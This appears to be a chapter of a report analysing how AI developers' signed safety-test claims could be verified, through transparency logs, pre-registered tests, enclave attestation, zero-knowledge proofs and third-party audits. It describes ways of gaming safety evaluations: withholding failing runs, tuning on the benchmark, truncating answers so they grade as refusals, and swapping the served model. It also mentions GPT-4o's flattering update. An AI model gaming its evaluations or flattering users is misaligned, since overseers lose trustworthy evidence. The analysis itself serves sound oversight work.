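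D could still tell two audiences different things. RFC 9943 allows many independent services, so D could register one statement in a log that customers use and the other in a log that the regulator uses. It also lets issuers register only the hash of a confidential document. Readers would then see that D had made two statements about M, but not that they disagreed. To rule this out, a regulator has to name the logs it accepts and demand to see the documents. Birkholz and colleagues write that "transparency does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers, but it holds them accountable". They leave liability and damage to reputation outside the design, so somebody else has to use the log's evidence to impose consequences.

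### Believing first and withdrawing trust later

The Coalition for Secure AI bases its guidance on "trust but verify". If R trusts D's identity and the signature is valid, R "can believe the information contained in the attestation", and withdraws trust only if the claim proves false. The Coalition also expects careful producers to gain market share because customers can now see their good records.

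Web certificates have worked this way for years, with browser makers as arbiters that can stop trusting an authority. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from two authorities, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, after a pattern of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. To limit disruption, Chrome continued to accept certificates they had issued by the end of July 2025, and their customers could buy new ones elsewhere. R would likewise have to decide whether to keep using models it had already installed, and D might be harder to replace than a certificate.

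Verifiers have been less reliable. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes how Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for one of Cloudflare's internet addresses without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Fina said they were for internal testing, and Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse. All twelve were in public logs. Cloudflare runs such logs and sells monitoring to others, yet it learned of the certificates only in September 2025, when outsiders reported them. Its monitoring did not raise alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses, and it had left alerts off for some domains because there were too many notices. Checking D's claim is harder than comparing the logs with a list of requested certificates, which is all Cloudflare had to do, because it requires running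 a large model on 3,000 harmful requests and judging the answers.

Google TrustFabric states that a log entry deserves confidence if, and only if, someone actively verifies all entries and there is some recourse when one is bad. Applied to the Coalition's advice, this means R may believe D's signed test result if R knows that somebody reruns such tests and that D would feel some penalty for a false result. Even then, the first relying parties to believe a false claim are harmed before everyone else learns to distrust D. A hospital or a power company should therefore verify the claim before use.

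The Coalition also writes that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures" by letting them prove the integrity and lineage of their models. This is true in at most one situation, when someone tampers with M after release and the altered copy causes harm. D can then show that the files differ from the ones it signed. If M itself causes the harm, the signature proves that the harmful model is D's and that D called it safe. The claim of immunity also contradicts the Coalition's own list of the benefits of signing, which includes accountability. Lawyers who advise companies on disclosure see written claims as a source of risk. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, warn that others may now compare every compliance record required by US state AI laws with what the company tells investors, customers and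 the public, and that discrepancies expose the company to lawsuits and regulatory action.

Google's April 2025 announcement draws a similarly unsupported conclusion. Google recommends signing a model during training and verifying it at each later step. It concludes that this "guarantees that each model user can trust the model", as long as nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. R can't check that assumption from the signature, because a compromised training system would sign its output too. Even if the infrastructure is sound, R knows that it has the model D trained, but that model may still help people build weapons because D trained it badly. Google's more modest claim, that users can verify that they are running exactly the model the developers created, is accurate. Its hope that signed records will speed up the response to incidents is also well founded. If investigators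 find that a dataset was poisoned, they can use signed records to identify the models that used it, as long as those records are true.

### When lying pays

Whether accountability keeps D honest depends on what D stands to gain and lose. Let *G* be D's gain from a false claim, *p* the chance that someone exposes it, and *L* what exposure would cost D in fines, lawsuits and lost customers. D's expected profit from lying is *G* − *pL*, so lying pays when

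```
G  >  p × L
```

If a lie would earn the signer $50 million and the chance of detection is 30%, the signer must stand to lose more than 50 / 0.30, or about $167 million, if caught to make lying unprofitable. At a 5% chance of detection, the loss must exceed $1 billion.

Corporate fraud gives a rough idea of *p*. When the audit firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its former clients came under unusual scrutiny, which exposed frauds that might otherwise have stayed hidden. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used this episode to estimate that only a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. If *p* were a third, the threshold would be $150 million. But auditors, analysts and a securities regulator examine public companies' accounts, and few people look as closely at a developer's safety tests, so D's chance of getting caught is probably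 lower.

Signing affects only part of *p*. For D to be exposed, someone must find out that the claim is false and then prove that D made it. Suppose the first has a 40% chance and the second, without a signature, has a 75% chance, which multiply to the 30% above. A signature helps by raising the second figure to nearly 100%, so *p* rises to about 40% and the necessary loss falls from $167 million to about $125 million. But if nobody can find out that the claim is false, *p* is zero with or without a signature, and no penalty is large enough.

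Delayed exposure and limited assets weaken deterrence further. If the lie is exposed three years after the gain, and D values money a year from now at 10% less than money today, the loss needed to deter D grows from $167 million to about $229 million. A small developer may not have that much to lose. A company worth $20 million, facing a 30% chance of detection, has little financial reason not to tell a lie that would earn it more than $6 million.

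### Claims that nobody can check

Critics of signed claims can therefore argue that most of what developers publish fails the Claimant Model's own rule. In *From Claim to Check*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Chaudhury examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers. Chaudhury scored each claim on a six-field reproducibility rubric to determine whether an outsider could validate it using only the information released with it. Only about 13 of the 61 claims (21%) were directly verifiable. The main reasons for failure were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure and lack of access to what an outsider would need to repeat the evaluation.

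The sample is small, and a claim that fails the rubric may still be true. An auditor with access to the developer's systems could also check claims that the public can't. But a larger study, Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, had similar results. It rated 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a public benchmarking project, and found 38.1% of them well supported. Safety claims did worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. Signing these documents would have made every claim in them attributable, but it would not have changed the share that anyone can check.

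*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that existing privacy and consumer-protection agencies probably lack the AI expertise to investigate a complaint that a developer's legally required training-data disclosure is misleading. It advises lawmakers not to require disclosures that are impossible to verify unless they also set up a process to support verification.

### Committing to a test in advance

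Defenders of signed claims reply that the developer can fix two of Chaudhury's three causes of failure through better drafting. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard written in consultation with 23 experts, already offers some guidance by listing what a developer should report about tests for chemical and biological dangers. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared published reports with the standard and found that 16 of the 23 criteria had been at least partly met by one report or another. Most of the good practice therefore already existed, but it was scattered across companies, and individual reports did much worse. OpenAI's report on its o3 model met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another, counting partial credit.

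D could go further and register its plan in a log before running the test:

```
model        sha256 7c1e...a904
benchmark    sha256 of B's 3,000 requests
grader       sha256 of the grading program
attempts     10 per request, settings listed
metric       requests with at least one compliant answer
threshold    pass if 3 or fewer
result due   within 30 days, pass or fail
```

The log's timestamp proves that the plan came first. If publishing the harmful requests would be dangerous, D can register only their digest and later show the requests to verifiers, who can confirm that D hasn't swapped any. Once the plan is public, D can't quietly drop the nine requests that M failed, switch to a more lenient metric or move the threshold. Normally R can't tell how many unflattering results D has withheld, but the due date lets R see when D has failed to deliver a result it promised.

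A precise claim also takes less work to test. Suppose M complied with nine requests but D signed a count of 0. A verifier with access to M and B reruns 300 of the 3,000 requests, chosen at random, which is a tenth of the work of repeating the whole test. If M answers as it did before, the verifier has about a 61% chance of finding at least one of the nine. If D knows that someone will do this, the loss needed to deter a $50 million lie falls to about $82 million, less than half the loss needed at a 30% chance of detection.

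D can still cheat by running the test in private, adjusting M until it passes and only then registering the plan. The log would show the official test's events in the right order but would not include the private runs. D could also have trained M on the requests in B. Letting an outsider choose new requests after D has registered M's digest would defeat both methods, but D would have to accept a test it does not control. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) argue in *Don't Trust the Process* that technical verification leaves dishonest developers loopholes of this sort and can create trust they haven't earned.

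D can replace "safe to deploy" with claims that somebody could refute, such as "M met the registered threshold on benchmark B" or "D's testers knew of no method, as of the signing date, that reliably gets M to explain how to make a nerve agent". Refuting the second would require access to D's internal records. But both claims are weaker than "safe to deploy", and R has to decide for itself whether they are enough to justify installing M.

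## The case for attesting the test instead of the promise

Even with a registered plan and a due date, D still runs the test and reports the number. In another group of proposals, the evidence comes from the machine that ran the test, or from a mathematical proof about the computation, instead of from D's report. D can't produce this evidence unless the test program returned 0 of 3,000. D's sincerity therefore no longer matters for that number, though it still matters for anything else D signs.

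One way to do this uses a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a protected area of a processor that isolates a computation and can sign a report of the code running in it. The other uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that somebody carried out a computation correctly without revealing its secret inputs. Enclaves are fast, but R must trust the companies that make the chips. Proofs need no special hardware, but producing one takes dozens of times as much computing as the test.

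### Remote attestation, step by step

An enclave helps R only if R can check from a distance what is running in it. RFC 9334, the Internet Engineering Task Force's architecture for such checks, calls the machine's signed report "evidence", the manufacturer's backing for it an "endorsement" and the comparison with a policy "appraisal". Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how this works on current hardware. For D's test, the steps would be:

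1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
2. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next before handing control to it. These hashes, called measurements, cover everything from the firmware to the program that runs benchmark B.
3. The chip signs a report containing the measurements, a nonce that R chose and a new public key that the enclave has just created for itself.
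4. R checks the certificate and the nonce, then compares the measurements with the values it expects.
5. If everything matches, D sends the weights and the benchmark's owner sends the requests, encrypted so that only this enclave can read them.

The logic of "says" and "speaks for" shows what has changed. Let V be the chip's manufacturer, *k* the chip's key, *e* the enclave's new key and *h* the digest of the test software:

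```
1.  V says (k speaks for a genuine chip)          the certificate
2.  k says (software h is running and holds e)    the signed report
3.  e says (M complied with 0 of 3,000)           the result
```

D does not appear in any of these lines. To believe the result, R must instead accept that V certifies only genuine chips, that the chip isolates the computation, and that software *h* does what R thinks it does.

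An enclave will compute and sign a digest for a program that prints "0 of 3,000" without running any test, just as it would for any other program. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the industry standards body Trusted Computing Group, notes that a software hash becomes meaningful only once it is tied to something like an audit. Trask and colleagues recommend publishing the source code in a form that always compiles to identical bytes, so that anyone can rebuild the software and compare digests. One honest person who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution. The processor's lowest-level code is closed, so R has to trust the manufacturer for that code. R also needs a current list of expected values because, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the strength of the evidence depends partly on how fresh that list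 is.

### An audit inside an enclave

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, turned this into a complete three-step procedure for testing models. It assumes that the developer won't share the weights, that the auditor won't share the test with the developer, and that neither trusts the computer's owner.

The first step is optional. The developer sends the encrypted model to an enclave, which quantizes it (stores the weights with fewer bits) so that it fits in memory. The enclave then publishes an attestation that links the digest of the original to the digest of the smaller copy.

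For the audit, the developer sends the model to a fresh enclave and the auditor sends the test code and data. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area where neither party's code can interfere with the measurements, and releases one overall result. The enclave's attestation ties that result to the digests of the model, code and data, and goes into a transparency log.

In the last step, an enclave serves the model to users. It fetches the audit record from the log, hashes the model it received and stops if the hash differs from the one in the record. Every answer comes with an attestation that binds the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result. A user who receives a harmful answer could later take that attestation to a regulator as proof that the audit missed something.

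Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, using a 4-bit quantized version of Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU), summarization and toxic conversations (ToxicChat). They repeated the runs without an enclave, and again with the 16-bit model on a GPU.

| | Enclave, 4 processor cores | Same cores, no enclave | Graphics processor, 16-bit model |
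|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The paper gives the overhead as 2.2 times the cost of ordinary processors and 21.7 times the cost of a graphics processor. The larger figure compares ordinary processors with a graphics processor, both without an enclave. Based on the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the graphics processor. D could still afford it for a model this small. If M gave 3,000 answers of 200 tokens each, the slow prototype would take almost four days and cost about $35.

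The quantized copy is a bigger problem than the price. The attestation from the first step proves that the copy came from the original, but the two behave differently. The 16-bit model scored more than seven points higher on MMLU, partly because of other differences in the setup. Even if D's 4-bit copy refuses all 3,000 requests, the original may still comply with a few.

Newer hardware largely removes the need for a smaller copy. NVIDIA's recent graphics processors can join an enclave, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, puts the overhead at under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and near zero for a 70-billion-parameter one. Schnabl and colleagues listed the lack of support for multiple graphics processors as a limitation, but *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes systems that have overcome it by encrypting the links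 between the processors and attesting to the whole arrangement.

### A trial with a commercial model

In November 2026, Trask and colleagues, many of them at Google, reported what they call the first test of this kind to run another organization's closed benchmark on a frontier-class commercial model. They loaded Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite into an enclave with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. The prompts, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, came from the unused reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Staff of AVERI, a non-profit that studies AI auditing, encrypted the prompts, decrypted the answers and judged them. Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model with its own private prompts.

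Keeping the prompts secret can stop a developer from training on the benchmark, on purpose or by accident, which a registered plan can't do. But in this trial the enclave protected only the questions and answers. AVERI's staff, working outside the enclave, judged which answers were harmful, so a relying party would need AVERI's signature for the score.

The trial also shows how far practice is from the five steps above. Rewriting Gemini's software so that outsiders could inspect all of it, or confine it to approved functions, would have taken too much engineering, and AVERI agreed to go ahead without that. Outsiders can't reproduce the operating system builds, because the builds take private signing keys as inputs. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report, so Google supplied the model, the cloud and part of the evidence about both. Trask and colleagues acknowledge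 these limits and plan to reduce them. They say the main bottleneck is now legal agreements and code review rather than computing overhead.

### Platforms that keep their own records

The same idea can apply to how a model was made. In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) built a training platform that itself signs the record of each training run. The developer uploads a dataset, a base model and settings, and can't run any other code on the platform. A worker process trains the model, hashes the inputs and outputs, records the software environment and signs an in-toto attestation with the platform's key. If D had trained M there, D could not have listed a clean dataset and trained on a different one.

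AIBoMGen uses no enclave, so R has to trust whoever operates the platform. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back it. The platform also greatly restricts developers, because it accepts only preset workflows for classification and regression in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. It is a proof of concept and can't be used to train a large language model.

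*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) attests to an AI agent's conduct instead of a score. The European Union's AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, controlled environments for testing AI systems before release, and requires authorities to supply written proof of what took place there. KNOX is a design for such a sandbox for agents that use software tools. For each user request, it draws up a signed list of the tools and system functions the agent may use and the regulations that apply. A monitor checks every action against the list before the agent can carry it out, and a signed record shows what the monitor allowed or blocked. Several regulators can check the record without seeing the model's weights or trusting each other. The attestations added less than 1% to running time on Intel and NVIDIA enclaves.

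The monitor can determine whether an agent called a forbidden tool by comparing its calls with the list of forbidden tools. Deciding whether an action complied with a privacy law requires judgment, which KNOX leaves to a fixed language model that reads the regulation and returns a verdict. The attestation then proves that this particular model approved the action. A regulator who wants to know whether the action was lawful still has to decide how reliable the model's verdicts are.

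### Proving a score without trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof removes the chip manufacturer from the argument. D first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that fixes them without revealing them. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022) explains one way to do this, in which the prover computes a hash of the hidden weights inside the proof and makes only the hash public. D then writes the test as a circuit, a fixed list of arithmetic operations and table look-ups that a proof system can check, and publishes the score with a proof of this statement:

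```
There are weights W such that
    Commit(W) = C
    y_i = F(W, x_i, r_i)                      for i = 1, ..., 3000
    g(x_1, y_1) + ... + g(x_3000, y_3000) = 0
```

Here C is the published commitment, *F* is the program that runs the model, *x_i* is a request, *r_i* is the random seed for sampling the answer, *y_i* is the answer, and *g* is the grader, which returns 1 if the model complied and 0 if it refused. The proof system must be sound, meaning that nobody with realistic computing power can prove a false statement except with negligible probability. It must also be zero-knowledge, meaning that R learns nothing about W except that the statement is true.

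R can check a long computation without repeating it. Suppose D claims that multiplying two large matrices, P and Q, gives the matrix T. R picks a random vector *v* and tests whether P(Q*v*) = T*v*. If all the arithmetic is modulo a prime *q*, a wrong T passes with probability at most 1/*q*. Multiplying matrices with 5,000 rows and columns by the standard method takes 125 billion multiplications, while R's test takes 75 million. Proof systems for language models combine similar random checks with commitments, so that R doesn't need the matrices.

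South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, packaged such proofs as signed evaluation results, which show that a model with fixed private weights reached a stated accuracy or fairness score on public data. They demonstrated the method on a range of real models, but large language models were much harder. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, a 2024 system, on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and found that it took 388 seconds to prove one inference and 2.4 seconds to verify it. The same paper proposes a much faster method, with commitments and checks that take milliseconds, but this method opens only the values along a path through the network and so leaves most of each computation unexamined.

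### What a proof costs now

Full proofs have since become practical for larger models. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves the computation of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 using a single graphics processor. Proving it for a text of 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds and costs about 6.4 cents at public prices. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model.

A company could not afford that overhead on every answer it serves, but a safety test is short. If each of B's requests and its answer filled 4,096 tokens, which is more than a refusal usually needs, proving all 3,000 would take a little over three days on one processor and cost about $190. R would receive roughly 395 gigabytes of proofs and could check them in about 16 hours on one processor core.

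However, Sable is not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights. D could run B once with 3,000 proofs, but the plan D registered earlier calls for ten attempts per request, which would need 30,000.

Anthropic's prototype, FlashProve, hides the weights. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) presents it as a way for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. According to Solberg, it proves inference for Llama 4 Maverick, which uses about 16 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, at about 111 tokens per second on one H100. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times what running the model takes.

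That speed comes with a limitation for testing, because by default each FlashProve proof checks only one token, the most likely continuation of a passage of up to 1,024 tokens. An optional setting checks every token of an answer, but against a looser standard. Solberg also points out that someone can cut an answer short and it will still verify as a shorter answer. Suppose M replied to a harmful request with "I can't help with that" and then gave the instructions anyway. D could submit only the opening sentence, with a valid proof, and the grader would count a refusal. Sable's proofs close this gap by also covering the point where the model stopped.

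Both systems prove claims about a model slightly different from the one companies normally run. Models usually compute with floating-point numbers, and the last digits of a sum depend on the order in which the hardware adds the numbers. A proof needs one exact answer, so both systems convert the model to whole-number arithmetic. For Qwen2.5-32B, Solberg found that the converted model's most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. Conversion also changed the style of another model, Qwen3-32B. On 1,319 school mathematics problems, the converted model began 527 answers in a step-by-step format, compared with 92 for the original. Since conversion can change how a model answers mathematics problems, D should not assume that it leaves refusals unchanged.

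D could solve this by also serving the converted model to the public. Solberg's software serves it at 79% of the speed of a common 8-bit version when handling 32 requests at once. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) instead produces proofs for ordinary floating-point serving, with random sampling and all the usual shortcuts. So far that has taken 450 seconds of GPU time for a 0.6-billion-parameter model.

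### The sentence that both methods support

If D runs the whole test, grader included, in an enclave or under a proof, R can conclude the following:

```
program   b3d0...77aa    B's 3,000 requests, the grader, the settings
weights   7c1e...a904    M
result    0 of 3,000
```

The attested claim is that this program, run on these weights, returned 0 failures out of 3,000 requests. D can't have seen nine failures and written 0, because the program produced the number. D also can't have dropped nine awkward requests, because the program's digest covers all 3,000. If D had run the program on a more cautious model, the digest for the weights would be different.

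A proof and a signature may identify M by different values. A model-signing manifest uses a SHA-256 digest, while the proof's commitment usually comes from a different hash function or a different arrangement of the data. Anyone can compute both values from the same files if the weights are public. If the weights are secret, someone has to prove or vouch that both values refer to the same model. Otherwise, D could prove the test result for one model and ship another.

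Attesting the test raises R's probability for the claim further than D's signature does. If D would sign a false count half the time, D's signature raises the probability from 0.70 to 0.82. Suppose the enclave leaves only one danger, a poor grader that returns 0 in one out of ten cases where M did comply. The chance of seeing the evidence when the claim is false then falls from 0.50 to 0.10, and R's probability rises to 0.96. The enclave doesn't prevent the grader's errors, because it runs a faulty grader exactly as written and signs the wrong total.

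The sentence also leaves out D's conclusion. People can dispute separately whether a true score on B is a reason to think M is safe, and who should have picked B.

### Who controls the hardware

Enclave designs usually assume that different companies own the computer and make the chip. Trask and colleagues say the guarantee holds unless the two collude, and it is reasonable to assume they won't when they have little in common. The argument is weaker for Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, as Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge, because Amazon both makes the security hardware and owns the machines. The Trusted Computing Group observes that cloud providers increasingly make their own chips.

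The published designs also differ in the attacks an enclave is expected to withstand. Schnabl and colleagues say their system resists attackers with physical access to the machine because the enclave encrypts its memory. Duddu and colleagues treat physical attacks as out of scope. The evidence favors the more cautious approach, since academic researchers showed in 2025 that people with physical access to a server could undermine attestation on current Intel and AMD processors. Both companies replied that their products are not designed to withstand such attacks.

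This is unlikely to affect most cloud users, because an attacker would have to get into a guarded building, but D may own the building. If R accepts an attestation from a machine in D's data center, R is therefore relying on the hardware in the situation that the manufacturers exclude. R should give more weight to a report from a machine that D's staff can't touch, and should check that the report really came from that machine. The Trusted Computing Group describes policies for comparing a device's serial number with records of where it is installed, although customers then depend on the cloud operator to keep those records honestly.

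Software weaknesses are easier to deal with. Researchers have repeatedly found side channels through which a malicious host can learn about or influence what an enclave is doing. An attestation report identifies the software and firmware versions, so R can refuse reports from versions with known faults. For a stored test result, R has to go back and check whether the enclave that produced it was running one of those versions.

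Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several manufacturers' hardware, so that each relying party can choose which attestation to believe. A forger would then have to forge all the attestations to convince everyone. But each extra enclave also receives the secret weights and test questions, so a flaw in any one could leak both.

Zero-knowledge proofs avoid these problems, since a proof is equally convincing whoever owns the computer. The mathematics or the software could still contain an error. Solberg puts the chance of a false proof getting through at about one in 2^103, if the underlying assumptions hold. Anthropic's team had a computer check the proofs that FlashProve's protocol is sound and hides the weights, but only tested the programs that implement it. A bug in the verifier could therefore let a false proof through even if the protocol is sound.

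### Runs that nobody publishes

An attested result is evidence about one run, and D may have done others. Suppose M answers with some randomness and has a one in 1,000 chance of complying with each request in B. D should expect about three failures per run, and the chance of a clean run, with no failures, is 5%. If D repeats the test 27 times, the chance of at least one clean run is 75%. D can publish that run with a valid attestation without disclosing the others.

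The number 27 comes from a real case, though it involved different models rather than repeated runs. Trask and colleagues cite research by Singh and others, who found that a leading developer tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, and then published the top scorer. Attestation would not have prevented this, since every score was presumably genuine.

Part of the remedy is to prevent D from controlling the random seed. In Sable, the seed depends on a value the client chooses, so D can't keep drawing seeds until one gives a favorable result. D can still adjust M slightly between runs. R could instead require the enclave to log each run publicly before D loads the weights, and to log the result afterward. The start has to be logged because whoever hosts an enclave can switch it off, which Trask and colleagues list as the host's one special privilege.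 A run with no logged result would then be visible, and D would have to explain it. Neither measure covers tests that D runs privately on ordinary computers, if D has a copy of the questions.

### The model behind the public service

R may never receive M's files, because most companies use commercial models through an online service, where they send a request to a model name and get text back. Without the files, R can't compute a hash to check whether the model that answers is the one with the attested score. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, call a safety claim "bound" if later users can reliably use the name to find the configuration that was tested. Otherwise the claim is "unbound". It may still be true of the tested system, but users can't reliably find that system again.

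In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o conspicuously flattering. OpenAI withdrew the update within four days, and the model kept the same name throughout. Researchers who had tested the model shortly before couldn't know whether their results still applied.

OpenAI has offered users a partial check by returning a "system fingerprint" with each answer, which is supposed to identify the configuration behind it. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these fingerprints between March and May 2026 by sending the same prompt to six model names from one account with fixed settings. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different fingerprints, and the most common one never accounted for more than 18.8% of a name's answers. Four of the six names included a date, which users generally take to mean a frozen version, but even the most stable of these returned 37 fingerprints.

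Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that even dated model names don't lead to a consistent configuration. That is true if "configuration" includes hardware and serving software, as it does for them. But the changing fingerprints don't show that OpenAI changed the weights, because OpenAI doesn't document exactly what the fingerprint covers, and moving a request to a different group of servers might be enough to alter it. Even so, R can't rely on a fingerprint that changes this often for unknown reasons to detect important changes, and OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated.

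Outsiders can also try to recognize a model by sending it test questions and comparing its answers with earlier ones. This needs no cooperation from D and may catch accidental changes. But a provider who knows the questions can tune a new model to give the old answers, so the method is weak against deliberate cheating.

Attested serving is stronger. In the last step of Schnabl and colleagues' procedure, the enclave refuses to load a model whose digest isn't in the audit record. R should ask whether the measurements also cover D's system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation), filters and any search tool, since any of these could change how the service handles a harmful request while the weights stay the same. The score carries over only if the test and the public service match in all of them.

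All this depends on D agreeing to take part. Ristea and Mavroudis add that attestation gives no protection against a provider who controls the whole attestation infrastructure. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds a similar limit after rating twenty ways of governing AI systems in use. It reports that commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them, but that none is adequate against a state that runs the service itself.

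Zero-knowledge proofs could link the tested model to the public one without trusted hardware, and D would not have to prove every answer. Suppose D commits to each answer before learning whether R will ask for a proof, and R asks for proofs of a random 1% of answers. If each proof takes 50 times as much computation as an ordinary answer, this would increase D's total computation by about half. If D were secretly using a cheaper model for one answer in ten, the chance that 100 such checks would all miss it is less than one in 30,000.

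## The case for having an independent party sign

An enclave or a proof can show that a developer's test ran as described, but the developer still chose the test, wrote the grader and decided which results to publish. Supporters of outside auditing want the testing and signing done by an auditor who has access to the model, knows how to test it and gains nothing from a good score.

Certification specialists classify assessments by who carries them out. In a first-party assessment, D assesses its own model and reports the outcome in a self-attestation. In a second-party assessment, R, or someone R hires, tests M before installing it. R has good reason to be careful, but other customers learn nothing unless R publishes the results. A third-party assessment comes from an organization that neither makes nor buys the model. In accreditation, a recognized body checks that the assessor is itself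 competent and impartial, and issues a certificate to that effect. If everyone signs digitally, R's software can follow the chain from the test result to the assessor and on to the accreditation body. R has to trust the accreditation body in advance, much as it trusts a root key.

Suppose an outside laboratory, L, runs benchmark B on M and signs "model M complied with 0 of 3,000 harmful requests in benchmark B". L's signature proves no more cryptographically than D's. It is better evidence that the statement is true if L has less reason to lie than D and has checked the result itself.

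The earlier figures can show how much the checking matters. R starts with a 70% probability that the count is true, and D would sign a false count half the time. R sees both signatures on a false count only if D signs it and L then fails to object. If L always signs true counts, R's probability after seeing both signatures is as follows.

| Chance that L signs a false count that D has signed | R's probability that the count is true |
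|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.20 | 0.96 |
| 0.05 | 0.99 |

In the first row, L countersigns whatever D sends, so R learns nothing from the second signature. Even an honest L can be near the top of the table, for example if it reuses D's grader and repeats D's mistakes.

L can be independent and still be unqualified to make some of the claims it might sign. The blog Data Leverage gives the example of a record in which a doctor attests that they reviewed 100 answers from a health chatbot and believe the answers meet the standard of care. A doctor is qualified to make that judgment. But L may know no more than D about how R will use M, in which case L is no more qualified than D to add "so it is safe to deploy".

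### Four levels of assurance

In 2020 Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and dozens of co-authors published a report on "verifiable claims" about AI. They argued that outsiders had few ways to check what developers said and recommended, among other things, a task force to study how to conduct and fund third-party audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed scheme in which auditors would use non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims and judge their practices against outside standards. Brundage now works at AVERI, the auditing non-profit that took part in Google's enclave trial, and several of the paper's other authors work for organizations that test models. These organizations would gain from wider demand for audits, which is a reason to look closely at the paper's claims about what an audit can detect.

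It defines four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

| Level | Typical access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited: weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate: months | Some access to the model's internals; samples of training logs; safety documents; staff interviews | Cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
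| AAL-3, high: several years | Full access to all models and training data; authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high: continuous | Tamper-evident records across all hardware; surprise inspections; several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden runs | Entirely new ways of cheating; unknown flaws in cryptography |

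Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, that an AAL-2 audit would cost $1 million or more, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI (general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best) and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if major investment began soon.

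AAL-1 and AAL-2, the two levels recommended for now, are the least able to expose a lie. At AAL-1, L would notice if D had invented the count, because L runs the test itself. But L mostly takes D's word for everything else, including whether the model answering its queries is the M that D will release. At AAL-2, L checks that the tested and released models match and repeats a sample of D's internal tests, but still assumes that D isn't actively deceiving L. A relying party worried mainly about a dishonest developer would need AAL-3 or AAL-4. At AAL-4, the auditors would rely on hardware attestation and cryptographic logs, so this approach would include the previous one.

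Brundage and colleagues also want audits to cover the whole company, because a sound result for one model can mislead people about the rest. D might release a well-guarded M while its own staff use a version without filters. D can also change M's filters or tools without changing the weights, so the paper proposes that each certificate list the conditions it depends on and lapse when one of them changes materially. Someone must then watch for such changes and withdraw the certificate.

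### What outside evaluators get to see

In January 2026, outside evaluations reached AAL-1 at best. According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators rarely if ever saw training data, the model's internals or even basic documents about how the developer had trained and deployed the model. In the most open engagements that they knew of, with the non-profits METR and Apollo Research, evaluators could query models and read some confidential documents. Evaluators also saw some of the models' written reasoning, tested versions trained not to refuse, interviewed one employee and received private assurances from the company on specific points.

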